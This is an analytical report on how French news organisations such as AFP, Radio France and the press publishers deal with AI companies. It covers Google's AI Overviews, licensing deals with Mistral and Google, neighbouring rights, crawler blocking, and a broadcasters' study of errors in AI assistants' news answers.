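Google says that withdrawal does not change a site's ranking, while publishers say that it reduces their visibility. Both can be true, because a site can keep its ranking and still get fewer clicks when a summary appears. The research company SISTRIX found that in Germany the share of users who click the first ordinary link falls from 27% to 11% when there is a summary. For a search made 1,000 times, a newspaper in that position would get 110 visits instead of 270.

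If the newspaper withdraws, Google can still write the summary from competitors' articles. The newspaper keeps its first link and its roughly 110 visits, but loses any extra visits from a link inside the summary. It would get the other 160 visits back only if so many publishers withdrew that Google could not write a summary. Radio France has nevertheless opted out.

A randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop users provides better evidence of the summaries' effect, finding that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links by 39.8%. It found no measurable difference in how visitors engaged with the sites, although Google argues that the lost clicks are mostly superficial and that the remaining visitors are more interested. The experiment did not take place in France, and its result for all searches may not apply to news.

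Apig cites an estimate by Arcom for European markets that already had the summaries. Duchêne (2026), in *Google AI summaries*, reports it as a traffic loss of 33% to 38%. CEPIC's *Google's AI services* (2026), an English translation of Apig's statement, instead attributes 33% to 38% of the loss to AI summaries, which would be only about seven percentage points for a site that had lost 20% of its traffic. The larger figure fits the experiment better, but Apig would need to give the regulator the underlying calculation.

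### The complaints against Google

Apig's complaint to the French competition authority on 11 August is mainly about how Google introduced the summaries. Publishers say they had to choose between updating their existing licence and withdrawing, after Google had decided to launch the summaries. Apig considers this a breach of Google's 2022 commitments to negotiate in good faith. The publishers want an order like the one against Meta in July, with a payment plan and new negotiations, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026).

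Google replied that publishers can choose whether to appear in the AI features. According to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026), Google also said it had changed how it calculates payments to take account of protected content in those features. This is a significant concession because Google accepts that it owes something for the summaries, but it leaves open which parts of a summary count as protected. If Google applied Szpunar's test strictly, it could treat most summaries as collections of facts that are free to use and pay very little for them.

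The authority could rule on Google's conduct without deciding whether the neighbouring right covers a text that a model has composed from ten articles. It only has to establish whether Google negotiated properly before the launch, which is a much easier question. Its president, Benoît Cœuré, had already said in July that Google must pay for protected content in AI Overviews, so publishers can expect a sympathetic hearing.

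In May 2026 a Munich court hearing a defamation case treated the summaries in Google's AI Overviews as the company's own words, so Google could not claim the legal protection of a company that only hosts what others write. This makes Google easier to sue over false summaries. But the more a summary is Google's own text, the harder it is for a newspaper to argue that it reproduces an article.

On 30 October, five other French organisations made public a complaint to the European Commission. They are the magazine publishers' union SEPM, the specialist press federation FNPS, the independent online publishers' union SPIIL, the online publishers' group GESTE and the digital marketing collective CPA. GESTE, SPIIL and CPA had warned in July, in GESTE's *Google AI Overviews AI Mode* (2026), that search was moving towards a "zero click" model in which users never leave Google.

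The organisations object that publishers depend on Google for their audience while Google uses their content to replace visits to their sites, without transparency or effective control. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that they have not published the complaint and that their statement contains no traffic figures. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the evidence.

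The complaint adds French material to an investigation the Commission opened in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. The European Publishers Council had complained in February 2026 that publishers could not do without the visibility they would lose by opting out, and that Google systematically breached the neighbouring right. Google called the claims inaccurate and an attempt to hold back useful features, according to Business Recorder's *Google hit by European publishers' complaint to EU over AI Overviews*.

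In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's new opt-out and what would influence that decision, according to a report carried by Euronext. The answers matter because the opt-out gives publishers little real choice if most of them object to the summaries' terms but stay in for fear of losing readers.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking competition law, or make it change its behaviour. Neither the Commission nor the French authority appears to have ruled on the complaints by early December 2026.

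### Quotations, links and the state of the law

AI answers also contain direct quotations and links. French copyright law permits short quotations that name the author and source, but only within another work that is, for example, critical or informative. An answer written by a machine may not qualify as a work, because copyright requires human creativity. The neighbouring right has its own disputed exception for very short extracts. Plain links are much safer, because the neighbouring right does not cover them and the Court of Justice held in 2014 that copyright does not require permission to link to a page that anyone can already open.

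| Use of a news article | Right that may apply | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Copyright, unless the text and data mining exception applies; probably not the neighbouring right | Szpunar thinks the exception generally applies, but the Court has not ruled |
| Grounding | Copyright and the neighbouring right, depending on how the system got the article and what wording the answer keeps | Open until the Court decides *Like Company v Google*; facts alone are free |
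| Quotation | Copyright and the neighbouring right, with exceptions for short quotations and very short extracts | The exceptions exist, but their limits for AI answers are disputed |
| Link | Generally none, if the page is freely accessible | Largely settled |

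## AFP as a supplier of news to AI companies

Some AI companies buy news even though no court has ordered them to. AFP has had a contract with Mistral since January 2025, and Google agreed in 2021 to pay the agency under the neighbouring right. Neither contract determines how other companies' AI systems may use AFP dispatches they find on clients' websites, where the public usually reads the agency's work.

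### How a news wholesaler earns its money

AFP works like a wholesaler. A newspaper pays for a subscription, receives a continuous feed and publishes the dispatches it wants, usually crediting the agency. The model works as long as enough clients want the same report, because they share the cost of producing it. To use invented figures, if AFP spent €3,000 covering an election abroad and 100 clients shared the cost equally, each would pay €30, far less than it would cost to send its own reporter.

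AFP offers the public only a small part of its output directly and, unlike a free news website, cannot fund itself through advertising. According to a Sénat report, French news agencies are not allowed to carry advertising, and their sales to publishers are falling. Lost clicks therefore hurt AFP mainly later, when its clients cut their subscriptions.

This kind of feed suits grounding well. Dispatches arrive in a regular format, with the time, language and subject attached, so developers don't have to crawl websites and strip out menus and advertisements. If AFP corrects a vote count, it sends a new version, while a newspaper's page may show the old figure for hours. The archive also helps, because questions about tonight's result often involve the previous one.

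The finance committee of the Sénat warned in its report on the 2026 budget that AI affects AFP even more than the rest of the written press. AFP edits its copy lightly so that very different media can republish it quickly. This also makes its dispatches easy to replace, because a text with little opinion or style loses almost nothing when a model rewrites it.

### The contract with Mistral

AFP and Mistral AI announced their partnership on 16 January 2025, the first of its kind for either company. In *Purr-fectly informed* (2025), Mistral AI promised that Le Chat, its AI assistant, would draw on the 2,300 dispatches that AFP produces each day in French, English, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Arabic. These dispatches cover fewer than 2,300 separate events, because AFP reports big stories in several languages and updates them as they develop.

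Le Chat also gained access to AFP's archive back to 1983, according to McKay's *Mistral and AFP Partner to Bring Reliable News to Le Chat Responses*. Particle.news' *Mistral AI Partners with AFP to Enhance Chatbot Accuracy Using Verified News* put the archive at 38 million articles. That would average about 2,500 a day over 42 years, which is plausible given AFP's current output.

The contract leaves out photographs, videos and infographics. TestingCatalog's *Le Chat users to gain access to AFP's multilingual news archive* attributed this to Mistral's focus on language models. The exclusion also suits AFP, which can sell its pictures separately, since a paraphrase can't replace them as it can a dispatch.

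Le Chat uses AFP's dispatches to ground its answers, but the contract does not let Mistral train its models on them. At the time, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described AFP's content as a module the company could disconnect when the contract expired.

Excluding training from the licence puts AFP in a much better position at renewal. After the last payment, a model trained on 38 million articles would keep what it had learned, but an assistant that relies on the feed would lose access to new articles. However, AFP earns nothing from the most valuable use of its archive unless it sells training rights to someone else.

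Mistral's announcement promised users "reliable and sourced information" but did not specify whether every answer based on an AFP dispatch would name the agency, or where the name would appear. This omission is important because AFP's chief executive wants citation as well as payment. It is unclear whether the contract is more precise.

The price is also secret. The Decoder's *In another sign of the great convergence, Mistral AI teams up* reported that the terms were "under wraps", and Particle.news called the deal "multi-million-euro". AFP said the partnership would last several years but gave no end date, so Mistral could be paying less than €1 million a year or several times that. It is also unclear whether the fee is fixed or depends on use.

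Mistral presented the feed as particularly valuable for businesses that adopt generative AI. AFP also wants to sell more to companies, as well as to foundations and public institutions, because its media clients have less money. A corporate communications department that follows the news through Le Chat may decide it does not need an AFP subscription, and Mistral, itself an AFP customer, would then be competing with AFP for other customers.

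Neither company appears to have announced a major change to the partnership since. In an October 2026 dispatch on the media companies joining SPUR, carried by Noovo Info, AFP mentioned only one AI partner of its own, Mistral. AFP may have smaller contracts it has not publicised, but it has evidently not signed a series of AI agreements since its first.

### The agreement with Google

AFP's agreement with Google, by contrast, followed a regulatory dispute. The two companies announced it in November 2021, more than two years after AFP first complained and four months after the French competition authority fined Google €500 million. It runs for five years and covers the whole EU, including countries that had not yet put the neighbouring right into national law. The EU-wide coverage was valuable to AFP because the directive protects news agencies less clearly than French law does.

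Google already found AFP's text and photographs on clients' websites and displayed extracts from them, without needing AFP to supply anything. Its agreement pays AFP for that display. Mistral pays for delivery of a feed that it could not otherwise obtain in full. A fall in Google's legal risk would therefore reduce what AFP can charge Google, but would matter less to a company that buys the feed for fast and complete news.

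In 2021, Fries argued that an agreement on the neighbouring right should last, unlike a commercial partnership. The right itself does continue after a contract ends, but the amount Google pays is less secure because AFP and Google have to agree on it again.

| | Google, November 2021 | Mistral, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What AFP provides | Permission to display its content online | A live text feed and the archive since 1983 |
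| Why the buyer pays | The neighbouring right, after orders and a fine | Its assistant needs current, checked news |
| Scope | The EU | Six languages, text only |
| Training | Not the purpose of the agreement | Excluded |
| Term | Five years | Several years, end date not disclosed |
| Price | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, reportedly several million euros |

The agreement also included a programme against disinformation, in which AFP offers fact-checking training on several continents. This makes it harder to tell how much Google pays for the neighbouring right itself.

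The five years, counted from the announcement, ended in November 2026. It is unclear whether AFP and Google have renewed the agreement, extended it temporarily or let it expire. If it expired, Google would still have no right to use AFP's content for free, because French law would require permission and Google's commitments to the competition authority would oblige it to negotiate.

AFP has some advantages in these talks that it lacked in 2021. Arcom can now set the payment if the two companies fail to agree, and Google has accepted that it owes something for protected content in AI summaries. Those summaries did not exist when the companies signed their first agreement, so a renewal that left them out would let Google use AFP's work in them without paying more.

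Lecaussin (2026), in *Google paie 400 titres de presse et augmente les liens*, reported that Google's voluntary "News AI" licensing programme now pays more than 400 publications worldwide, with Axios and CNN among the latest to join. Lecaussin argued that the programme and a Google announcement about adding more links were worth more than fifteen years of litigation. It is unclear whether AFP takes part in the programme.

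The argument has some merit for publishers that receive money without paying lawyers, but AFP's own history with Google is evidence against it. Google offered the French press no money voluntarily before the authority intervened. Because no law requires the programme, Google can also choose the participants and end the payments. Google may have been more willing to start it because regulators in several countries were already investigating its use of news.

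### What the money means for AFP

AFP had revenue of €326.4 million in 2024 and a net profit of only €200,000, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2025). An extra €1 million a year from an AI company would have multiplied that profit by six but raised revenue by only 0.3%. Contracts of this size can make the difference between a loss and a profit for the year, but are too small to finance a worldwide network of reporters.

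The next year was worse. The Sénat's finance committee reported that AFP expected its commercial income in 2025 to fall €8.4 million short of the budget. The end of its partnership with Meta, which had paid AFP to check claims on its platforms, could cost it up to €6.5 million. AFP also lost €1.1 million in contracts with the American government and its international broadcasters, and about €1 million from clients that cancelled subscriptions after the United States cut foreign aid.

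Those three losses add up to €8.6 million, slightly more than the entire shortfall. The Meta figure is a maximum, and gains elsewhere may have hidden other losses, but the total makes a large direct loss to AI in 2025 unlikely. The committee nevertheless named AI as one cause of AFP's difficulties. There is better evidence that AI and the platforms harm AFP more slowly, by weakening the newspapers that buy from it.

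Fries gave staff a more specific explanation in June 2025, five months after the Mistral contract. He said AFP had "overestimated our ability to get big tech to recognize and pay" for its intellectual property, and that the political change in the United States had removed any pressure on technology companies to respect copyright. AFP had apparently budgeted for more income from technology companies than it received.

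AFP responded with a plan to save about €12 million. It is offering incentives to retire, hiring more foreign correspondents on local contracts and freezing posts. Staff account for more than three-quarters of its operating costs, so it can hardly save that much without affecting the newsroom. The plan assumed that state funding would rise as agreed.

AFP made a profit in 2025 for the seventh year in a row, according to accounts its board approved in April 2026, but its commercial sales fell for the first time since 2018. State funding has partly offset the decline. The 2026 budget bill provided €147.2 million for AFP, €4.2 million more than in 2025, an increase equal to half of that year's commercial shortfall. Of the total, €23.2 million pays for the government's subscriptions and €124 million compensates the agency for its general-interest missions.

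AFP's journalists disagree with management about where the rest of the agency's funding should come from. The SNJ-CGT union's leaflet *Pour une AFP forte, exigeons plus de l’État !* (October 2025) argued that diversified funding was failing to produce the expected results and that this left the public authorities as the remaining source. A Sénat opinion on the same budget was more hopeful about the market, concluding that only a major change in how the press and the platforms share value, including income from the neighbouring right and generative AI, could improve the economics of the press.

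On the figures so far, the union has the better short-term argument. A hypothetical €2 million a year from Mistral would replace less than a third of what AFP stood to lose from Meta. The longer-term comparison is less clear, because state funding depends on a strained public budget and an AI company could in principle buy much more than Mistral has.

### Selling to AI companies as a member of SPUR

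AFP's contracts with AI companies do not conflict with its membership of SPUR, because the coalition neither holds its members' rights nor asks them to stop selling their news. The contracts and the membership can also support each other. AFP's contract with Mistral predates SPUR's telemetry standard, but AFP could ask for reports that follow the standard when the contract is renewed.

AFP would learn how many of its 2,300 daily dispatches Le Chat uses, in which languages, and how often it cites them. If Le Chat mostly used French politics and football, AFP could price those services separately for the next buyer, but Mistral would have an equally good reason to offer less for the rest.

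### How other agencies sell to AI companies

The Associated Press entered the market before AFP. In July 2023 it licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, and in January 2025, a day before AFP and Mistral announced their deal, it agreed to supply a live feed for Google's Gemini assistant. AFP's deal allows Mistral to consult its archive but not to train on it.

The Associated Press, a non-profit cooperative of American news organisations, also has no state funding. In March 2024, Gannett and McClatchy, two of the largest US newspaper groups, announced that they would stop using its journalism. This suggests that an agency can lose important newspaper clients over cost alone. Technology companies are among the few customers that might replace them.

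When the Associated Press joined SPUR as a founding member, the coalition described it as one of the world's leading news licensors, InPublishing reported. Gert Ysebaert, the chief executive of Mediahuis, expected the AP's licensing experience to strengthen the standards. AFP has similar interests, but it has fewer AI contracts and no reported seat on the board, so it will probably have less influence.

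Reuters, the third global agency, belongs to Thomson Reuters, which makes most of its money selling information and software to lawyers, accountants and companies. In October 2024, Reuters agreed to let Meta's AI assistant use its reporting to answer questions about the news. Thomson Reuters has also told investors that much of Reuters' income from licensing content for generative AI was "transactional", meaning it came from individual sales and would not necessarily recur. The income of an agency that depends on such sales may vary from year to year. AFP's contract with Mistral excludes training, which makes a steadier income more likely, though perhaps a smaller one at first.

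National agencies are in a different position from these three. The European Alliance of News Agencies, a SPUR affiliate, describes its members as the primary source of original, verified reporting in and from their countries. Being the primary source gives some of them an advantage that AFP lacks on a big international story. A global agency is a poor substitute for a national agency that is the only organisation reporting daily from a small country's parliament. But an AI company may have so few users in that country that it accepts weaker answers.

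EANA said it joined mainly to represent news agencies. Its secretary general, Alexandru Giboi, wanted agencies to have a voice in the debate on how AI companies value journalists' work. Agencies need that voice in a coalition made up mostly of publishers, because the two groups can disagree about who should receive the report and the money when a publisher's page contains an agency's text.

### One dispatch on fifty websites

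Suppose AFP sends out the result of a mayoral election at 21:04. By 21:15, 50 client websites have published the dispatch. A user then asks an AI assistant who won, and the assistant reads the dispatch on one of those websites, which belongs to a regional newspaper. The company that runs the assistant has no contract with AFP.

The newspaper probably could not have given permission. Agency contracts ordinarily let clients publish the text in their own outlets but forbid them to resell it. *Le Monde* followed this principle in its 2024 agreement with OpenAI and expressly excluded agency copy. It is unclear what AFP's contracts now require of clients regarding AI, for example whether they must block certain crawlers.

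The newspaper's robots.txt file may still allow the crawler. This does not give the AI company a licence to the dispatch, because the newspaper cannot grant rights it does not have. But it makes the dispatch easy to access, even if most other clients block the crawler. If each of the 50 sites had a 90% chance of blocking the crawler, independently of the others, the chance that all of them blocked it would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Even at 99% per site, the crawler would find at least one open copy about 40% of the time.

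AFP could reduce the problem by requiring every subscriber to block AI crawlers, but some newspapers want to admit them, perhaps because they have AI contracts of their own. The requirement would also have to distinguish agency dispatches from the newspaper's own articles. Robots.txt can do this if the newspaper publishes dispatches in a separate section of its site, but many newspapers mix the two, and some add a paragraph of their own to the agency's text.

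The assistant will most likely cite the newspaper, because AFP often has no free page with the same dispatch to link to. A good answer could name the agency and link to the newspaper, but the assistant would have to recognise that the credit at the end of the article identifies the source.

If a licence requires a usage report, the report would go to the newspaper because the dispatch is at the newspaper's web address, and the newspaper would appear to be the publisher of the whole dispatch. It is unclear whether version 1.0 of SPUR's standard lets a report name both the site and the original supplier.

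| Contract that the AI company has | Who permitted the use of the dispatch | Likely credit | Likely recipient of the report | Who earns money from this use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AFP, and the assistant uses the feed | AFP | AFP | AFP | AFP |
| With AFP, but the assistant reads the newspaper's page | AFP, if the contract covers copies on client sites | The newspaper | AFP only if someone identifies the text as its own | AFP under a fixed fee; perhaps nobody under a fee per use |
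| With the newspaper only | Nobody, if the contract excludes agency text | The newspaper | The newspaper | The newspaper, or nobody if the parties filter out agency text |
| With neither | Nobody | The newspaper, if anyone | Nobody | Nobody |

Only the direct feed gives AFP permission, credit, reporting and payment together. AFP therefore has a strong commercial reason to sell to AI companies itself rather than wait for money to reach it through its clients. For the same reason, a contract with one company solves little, because Mistral's feed does not cover another developer's assistant that reads the same dispatch on a newspaper's site.

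A permanent identifier would help with the rest. News agencies already give each item in their feeds a unique code. If the newspaper's software kept the code in the page and the AI system copied it into its report, AFP and the newspaper could both receive a record of the same use. The 50 clients would have to change their publishing systems for the agency's benefit, so AFP might need to offer them something in return, such as a share of the income.

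If AFP and the newspaper have not agreed on a split, the AI company could be charged twice. For example, if an assistant gave 10,000 answers based on the newspaper's copy, at a hypothetical price of one cent each, the company should owe €100, but AFP and the newspaper could each claim that amount. If they agreed on 80% for AFP and 20% for the newspaper, they would receive €80 and €20. The newspaper's share would reward it for publishing the text where the assistant could find it, though AFP might reasonably object that it did not want the assistant to find the text there.

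In 2021 the French competition authority ruled against Google over news agency work that appears in other companies' publications. The ruling supports AFP's claim to a share of payments, but it concerned extracts that Google displayed. Under Szpunar's proposed test, an AI company may owe nothing to AFP or the publisher if its assistant takes only the winner and the margin from a report on a contest.

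### Fries's case for citation and payment

Fries argued that AI companies should recognise, cite and pay for "value at the source". The claim to citation is easier to defend than the claim to payment, and Fries gave a reason for it that does not depend on property. Archimag's *L'AFP rejoint la coalition SPUR pour encadrer l’utilisation de ses contenus* (2026) quoted him as arguing that the traceability of content is also a condition of public trust.

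An assistant that reads the election result on three of the 50 websites may cite three newspapers, and the user may think that three newsrooms have confirmed it. But the figure came from one AFP reporter, who may have misheard the official who read it out. If AFP corrects the figure, some of the copies may keep the mistake and seem to outweigh the correction. Naming AFP shows the user that the three reports have a single source, which is useful even if AFP has no right to payment.

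Payment is harder to justify, because the fact that a candidate won is free to reuse, and should be. If AFP could charge for that fact, a rival newspaper might need its permission to report who the mayor is. Newspapers have always rewritten one another's news, and AFP's own reporters quote other media that report a story first.

In reply, Fries stresses that AFP's journalists gathered and checked the information, which costs money even if nobody owns the result. In the earlier example, 100 clients paid €30 each for €3,000 of election coverage. If 20 of them left because their readers had moved to AI assistants, the coverage would still cost €3,000, so the other 80 would have to pay €37.50 each, and the higher price might lead more clients to leave.

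This is a good argument that someone must pay for original reporting. It does not prove that AI companies must, because the state could pay, as it already does for AFP's general-interest missions. AFP would also need a principle such as that companies that earn money from information should help pay to produce it. Many people would accept that. French law applies a similar principle to press publications, but not to facts.

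AFP can avoid much of the difficulty by selling a service. Le Chat's users want an election result a minute after the count, in their own language, with corrections. Copyright law has no bearing on whether such a feed is worth buying. A company that scrapes newspapers instead saves the fee but has to find the dispatch, guess whether it is current and accept the legal risk. AFP can therefore charge as much as avoiding those problems is worth to the company, which may be well below what AFP thinks its reporting is worth.

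Competition from other agencies lowers the price further. The Associated Press and Reuters will usually report the same main facts about a presidential election or an earthquake within minutes. An AI company needs only one of the agencies, perhaps two as a check, and can ask each for a better offer. In public, AFP answers by pointing to its network, which covers 150 countries, and its six languages. This argument is persuasive for French and Arabic, and for parts of Africa where AFP has more reporters than its rivals, but weak for American politics in English. Mistral, a French company with many French-speaking users, was probably AFP's most natural first customer, and a developer in California may value those strengths less.

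AFP's media clients also object that they pay for dispatches to attract readers to their sites, while AFP now supplies the same dispatches to an assistant that can answer those readers directly. Suppose AFP earned €100 million a year from media clients and €3 million from a new AI contract (both figures are invented). The contract would lose AFP money if it led the clients to cut their spending by more than 3%.

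The calculation should include only the cuts that the contract itself causes. If AFP refused to sell, the AI company could buy from Reuters, and the newspapers would lose the same readers while AFP lost the fee. This argument is convincing for news that all three agencies cover. It is much weaker for French regional politics, where AFP may be the only agency an assistant could use and its refusal would give the newspapers some protection.

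AFP can also point to its search for customers outside the media. It told the Sénat's finance committee that it saw technology companies, institutions, foundations, businesses and public administrations as sources of growth. The committee hoped the strategy would succeed, because otherwise the planned increases in state funding would merely make up for AFP's declining competitiveness. On this view, if AFP refused all AI contracts to protect its newspaper clients, it would be relying on the shrinking part of its market.

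Newspaper publishers can press their objection inside AFP because they have seats on its board. They could ask the agency to reserve some services for media clients, or to send them dispatches shortly before AI assistants receive them. A 30-minute delay would matter on election night but hardly at all the next morning. It would also make the feed less useful for the questions Mistral bought it to answer.

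## Radio France and publicly funded journalism in AI systems

Taxes pay for most of Radio France's work, so it can refuse AI companies with less financial risk than AFP. It began blocking OpenAI's crawler in 2023 and withdrew from Google's AI summaries in October 2026. But a public broadcaster is supposed to reach everyone, including people who now ask an AI assistant for the news instead of turning on the radio.

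### From blocking a crawler to leaving Google's summaries

In August 2023, Radio France blocked OpenAI's crawler GPTBot from its websites, a few weeks after OpenAI published instructions for doing so. The private television group TF1 and France's international public broadcaster, France Médias Monde, did the same. Radio France's digital director, Laurent Frisch, objected to companies looting its content without permission.

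Google was harder to refuse. The Autorité de la concurrence (2024) found in its decision on Bard that, until late September 2023, publishers could keep their work out of the chatbot only by blocking all indexing by Google. This was hardly practical for a broadcaster that wants the public to find its programmes.

Radio France later adopted an AI charter, which is undated but has an annex from March 2025. The charter mostly covers the broadcaster's own use of AI. Radio France promises human supervision, labels on content made largely with AI, and respect for the rights of people who create journalistic and cultural work. The charter has no rules on crawlers or on licensing content to AI companies. Radio France also promises "ever more universal" (translated from French) access to its programmes and the large-scale distribution of reliable information, goals that an AI assistant could in principle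 help with.

The annexes are stricter about what goes on air. Radio France's *Annexe à la Charte d’engagements et d’usages de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) bans staff from using AI to generate text, sound or images from scratch, except to teach the public about AI or to run internal experiments. *Voix et audio de synthèse* (2026) forbids synthetic voices that could take the place of Radio France's journalists, presenters or guests. Cloning a person's voice requires their consent under a contract.

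Radio France opted out of Google's AI summaries on 8 October 2026, at the same time as the SPUR announcement. The Satellifacts headline mentions only AI Overviews, but Google's setting also covers AI Mode, so Radio France has presumably opted out of both. Its ordinary search links remain. The setting does not cover training, although The Keyword noted in June that the British regulator had also ordered opt-outs from training and fine-tuning.

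It is unclear which of its domains Radio France withdrew. This matters most for franceinfo, because the public television group France Télévisions publishes its main website, with contributions from Radio France. An opt-out for radiofrance.fr would not remove that site from the summaries or cover podcasts that Radio France distributes through other companies' platforms.

Radio France's reasons for leaving the summaries are unclear. French online publishers had complained in July, through GESTE and other bodies, that Google launched the features before resolving their questions about the opt-out and its effect on visibility. Radio France had the same grounds for complaint and less to lose by opting out.

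No figures on the effect of the opt-out appear to be public. To measure it, Radio France would need to compare its traffic with that of a similar site that stayed in the summaries over the same weeks. Comparing its own visits before and after October would not be enough, because a large news event can change a broadcaster's traffic more than a search setting does.

### No known licence with an AI company

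Radio France has no publicly known agreement to license content to an AI company. AFP's dispatch on the October intake, carried by Noovo Info, named the AI partners of several media groups, including News Corp, *Le Monde*, Axel Springer and AFP itself, but none for Radio France. A confidential contract remains possible. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* (Tobitt, 2026) describes new Google deals that prevent the publishers who signed them from opting out of AI indexing, so the opt-out is weak evidence that Radio France has no contract with Google.

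In March 2025 Radio France was transcribing audio with OpenAI's Whisper and testing models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as Mistral's chatbot. It runs Whisper on its own infrastructure, so it can transcribe an interview without sending the recording to OpenAI. Staff who use an online tool such as Google's NotebookLM upload material to it, and the terms of service determine what Google may do with that material. But being a customer for transcription or research tools does not give OpenAI or Google permission to use Radio France's journalism to answer the public's questions in ChatGPT or Gemini.

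### Which rights Radio France could license

Written articles would be the simplest to license. Copyright protects the text, and Radio France can license it as far as its agreements with its journalists allow. The press publishers' neighbouring right may apply too, but it covers only press publications, which must consist mainly of written work, and much of Radio France's main website is audio. The local news pages of its ici network are more likely to qualify.

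Broadcasters have their own neighbouring right under Article L. 216-1 of the Intellectual Property Code. Anyone who wants to copy a broadcaster's programmes or make them available to the public needs its permission, generally for 50 years after the first broadcast. The producer of a sound recording, including a podcast that was never broadcast, has a similar right, which covers speech as well as music and usually lasts 70 years from publication.

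These rights last much longer than the press publishers' two years, but they are harder to earn money from, because online services' duty to supply usage data and Arcom's new power to set a payment apply only to the press publishers' right. If an AI company copies Radio France's podcasts without permission, Radio France would probably have to sue. It also has to opt out of text and data mining for its audio, because the mining exception covers recordings and broadcasts too.

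Radio France does not own everything its audience hears. Its contract with Sacem lets it broadcast songs but does not let it pass them on to an AI company, and Sacem opted its members' music out of text and data mining in October 2023. The Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which keeps France's broadcasting archives, holds the exploitation rights to much of the older public radio archive. Radio France's app and website also carry podcasts by independent publishers, under a distribution agreement announced in PIA's *Indie podcasters get onto the Radio France platform*. An agreement to distribute a podcast to listeners does not by itself allow Radio France to sell it to an AI developer.

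Take an invented 30-minute podcast episode about a town whose drinking water is polluted.

| Part of the episode | Length | Who else may hold rights | Could Radio France license it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and narration by a staff journalist | 12 minutes | The journalist | Yes, if the journalist's agreement covers such licences |
| Interviews with residents and a chemist | 9 minutes | The interviewees, in their words and voices | Probably for use in written answers, but not for cloning their voices |
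| An actor reading from a novel | 4 minutes | The novelist or publisher, and the actor | No |
| A song | 3 minutes | Songwriters, performers and a record company | No |
| A radio report from 1985 | 2 minutes | INA | No |

Radio France could license at most 21 of the 30 minutes without asking an outside rights holder. For an assistant that answers in text, Radio France could supply a transcript of those minutes and the written summary from the episode's web page. Someone would have to mark the excluded passages in every episode, and removing the novel might leave the journalist commenting on a missing text. News bulletins contain much less borrowed material and would be cheaper to prepare.

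Licensing the same episode to train a voice model would raise a further problem, because Radio France has promised not to clone anyone's voice without a contract and could hardly let an AI company do so with recordings of its guests. SPUR's telemetry standard supports audio, but a usage report would have to identify the passage, not just the episode, for anyone to tell whose work the AI system had used.

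### The 2025 study of news answers

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of how AI assistants handle the news. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, including Radio France, took part and worked in 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

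Each question came with a request to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally blocked the assistants lifted their blocks during the test. Journalists then assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and separation of opinion from fact.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Serious inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. These figures overlap because an answer could have several problems. The 45% covers all significant problems, not only false information.

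Google's Gemini did much worse than the other assistants. The journalists found significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 34%.

Radio France's journalists assessed answers in French, including answers to the question of whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer presented a joke by the Radio France comedian Charline Vanhoenacker as fact and cited Radio France as a source. Publishers in SPUR want AI companies to credit them, but here the credit made the error worse because it attributed to a public broadcaster a claim that no newsroom had reported.

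The study has weaknesses as a measure of AI assistants in general. Its assessors worked for organisations that want AI companies to change their behaviour, and the assessors did not apply the same criteria to a sample of ordinary news articles. The instruction to use one broadcaster's sources may have produced answers that a normal user would not get. With 30 questions and four assistants, each broadcaster had about 120 answers to the common questions. A rate of 45% in a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the study is much more informative about the whole group than about French answers alone.

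Assistants had already improved by the time of the EBU study. In an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% in the BBC's share of the EBU study. It is unclear whether the EBU has since published a comparable round. The companies have replaced their models several times since June 2025, so the error rates should not be taken as current. The study is still evidence that many answers were badly sourced or wrong even when broadcasters opened their websites to the assistants.

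### Whether publicly funded news should be free for AI systems

French taxpayers have already paid for France Inter's reporting, and letting an AI assistant read it costs almost nothing extra. The assistant's users are often those same taxpayers. A 20-year-old who never listens to the radio has as much claim to Radio France's election coverage as a loyal listener, and an assistant may be the only way to reach that person. UNESCO (2024), in an appeal on behalf of radio, called information a public good and argued that changes in technology should expand people's right to receive it. The appeal was not about AI, but its argument extends easily to assistants.

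This is a strong argument for giving everyone access to the journalism, but a weaker one for giving it to companies for free. Radio France already offers its news to everyone without a subscription, whereas an AI company may charge for its assistant or sell advertising beside the answers. If the company paid nothing for the journalism, French taxpayers would be subsidising a product sold around the world. EU law does not treat public funding as decisive either. The 2019 Open Data Directive, which makes many public-sector documents available for reuse, excludes those that public broadcasters hold for their public service work.

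Radio France had a similar dispute in 2019 with the podcast start-up Majelan, which offered the broadcaster's programmes free alongside its own paid podcasts. Radio France asked Majelan to remove them, objecting to the use of public service programmes to help attract customers to a private subscription. Majelan argued that Radio France had published them in open feeds for any app to use. Majelan sent listeners to the original programme, whereas an AI answer may replace it.

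However, private gain alone does not justify refusal. Newspapers quote France Inter's morning interviews every day and make money from the articles, and few people think they should pay. The articles usually name the station and keep the politician's words recognisable. If AI assistants reliably did the same, Radio France would have a much weaker case for keeping them out.

Direct contact with listeners is harder to replace. Someone who listens to a bulletin for the weather may also hear about a strike or a war, while an assistant mostly answers the question it is asked. If fewer people came to Radio France directly, it would lose little advertising income but could lose public support. Voters who get its reporting through an assistant may not know they are using Radio France, and may see less reason to keep paying for it.

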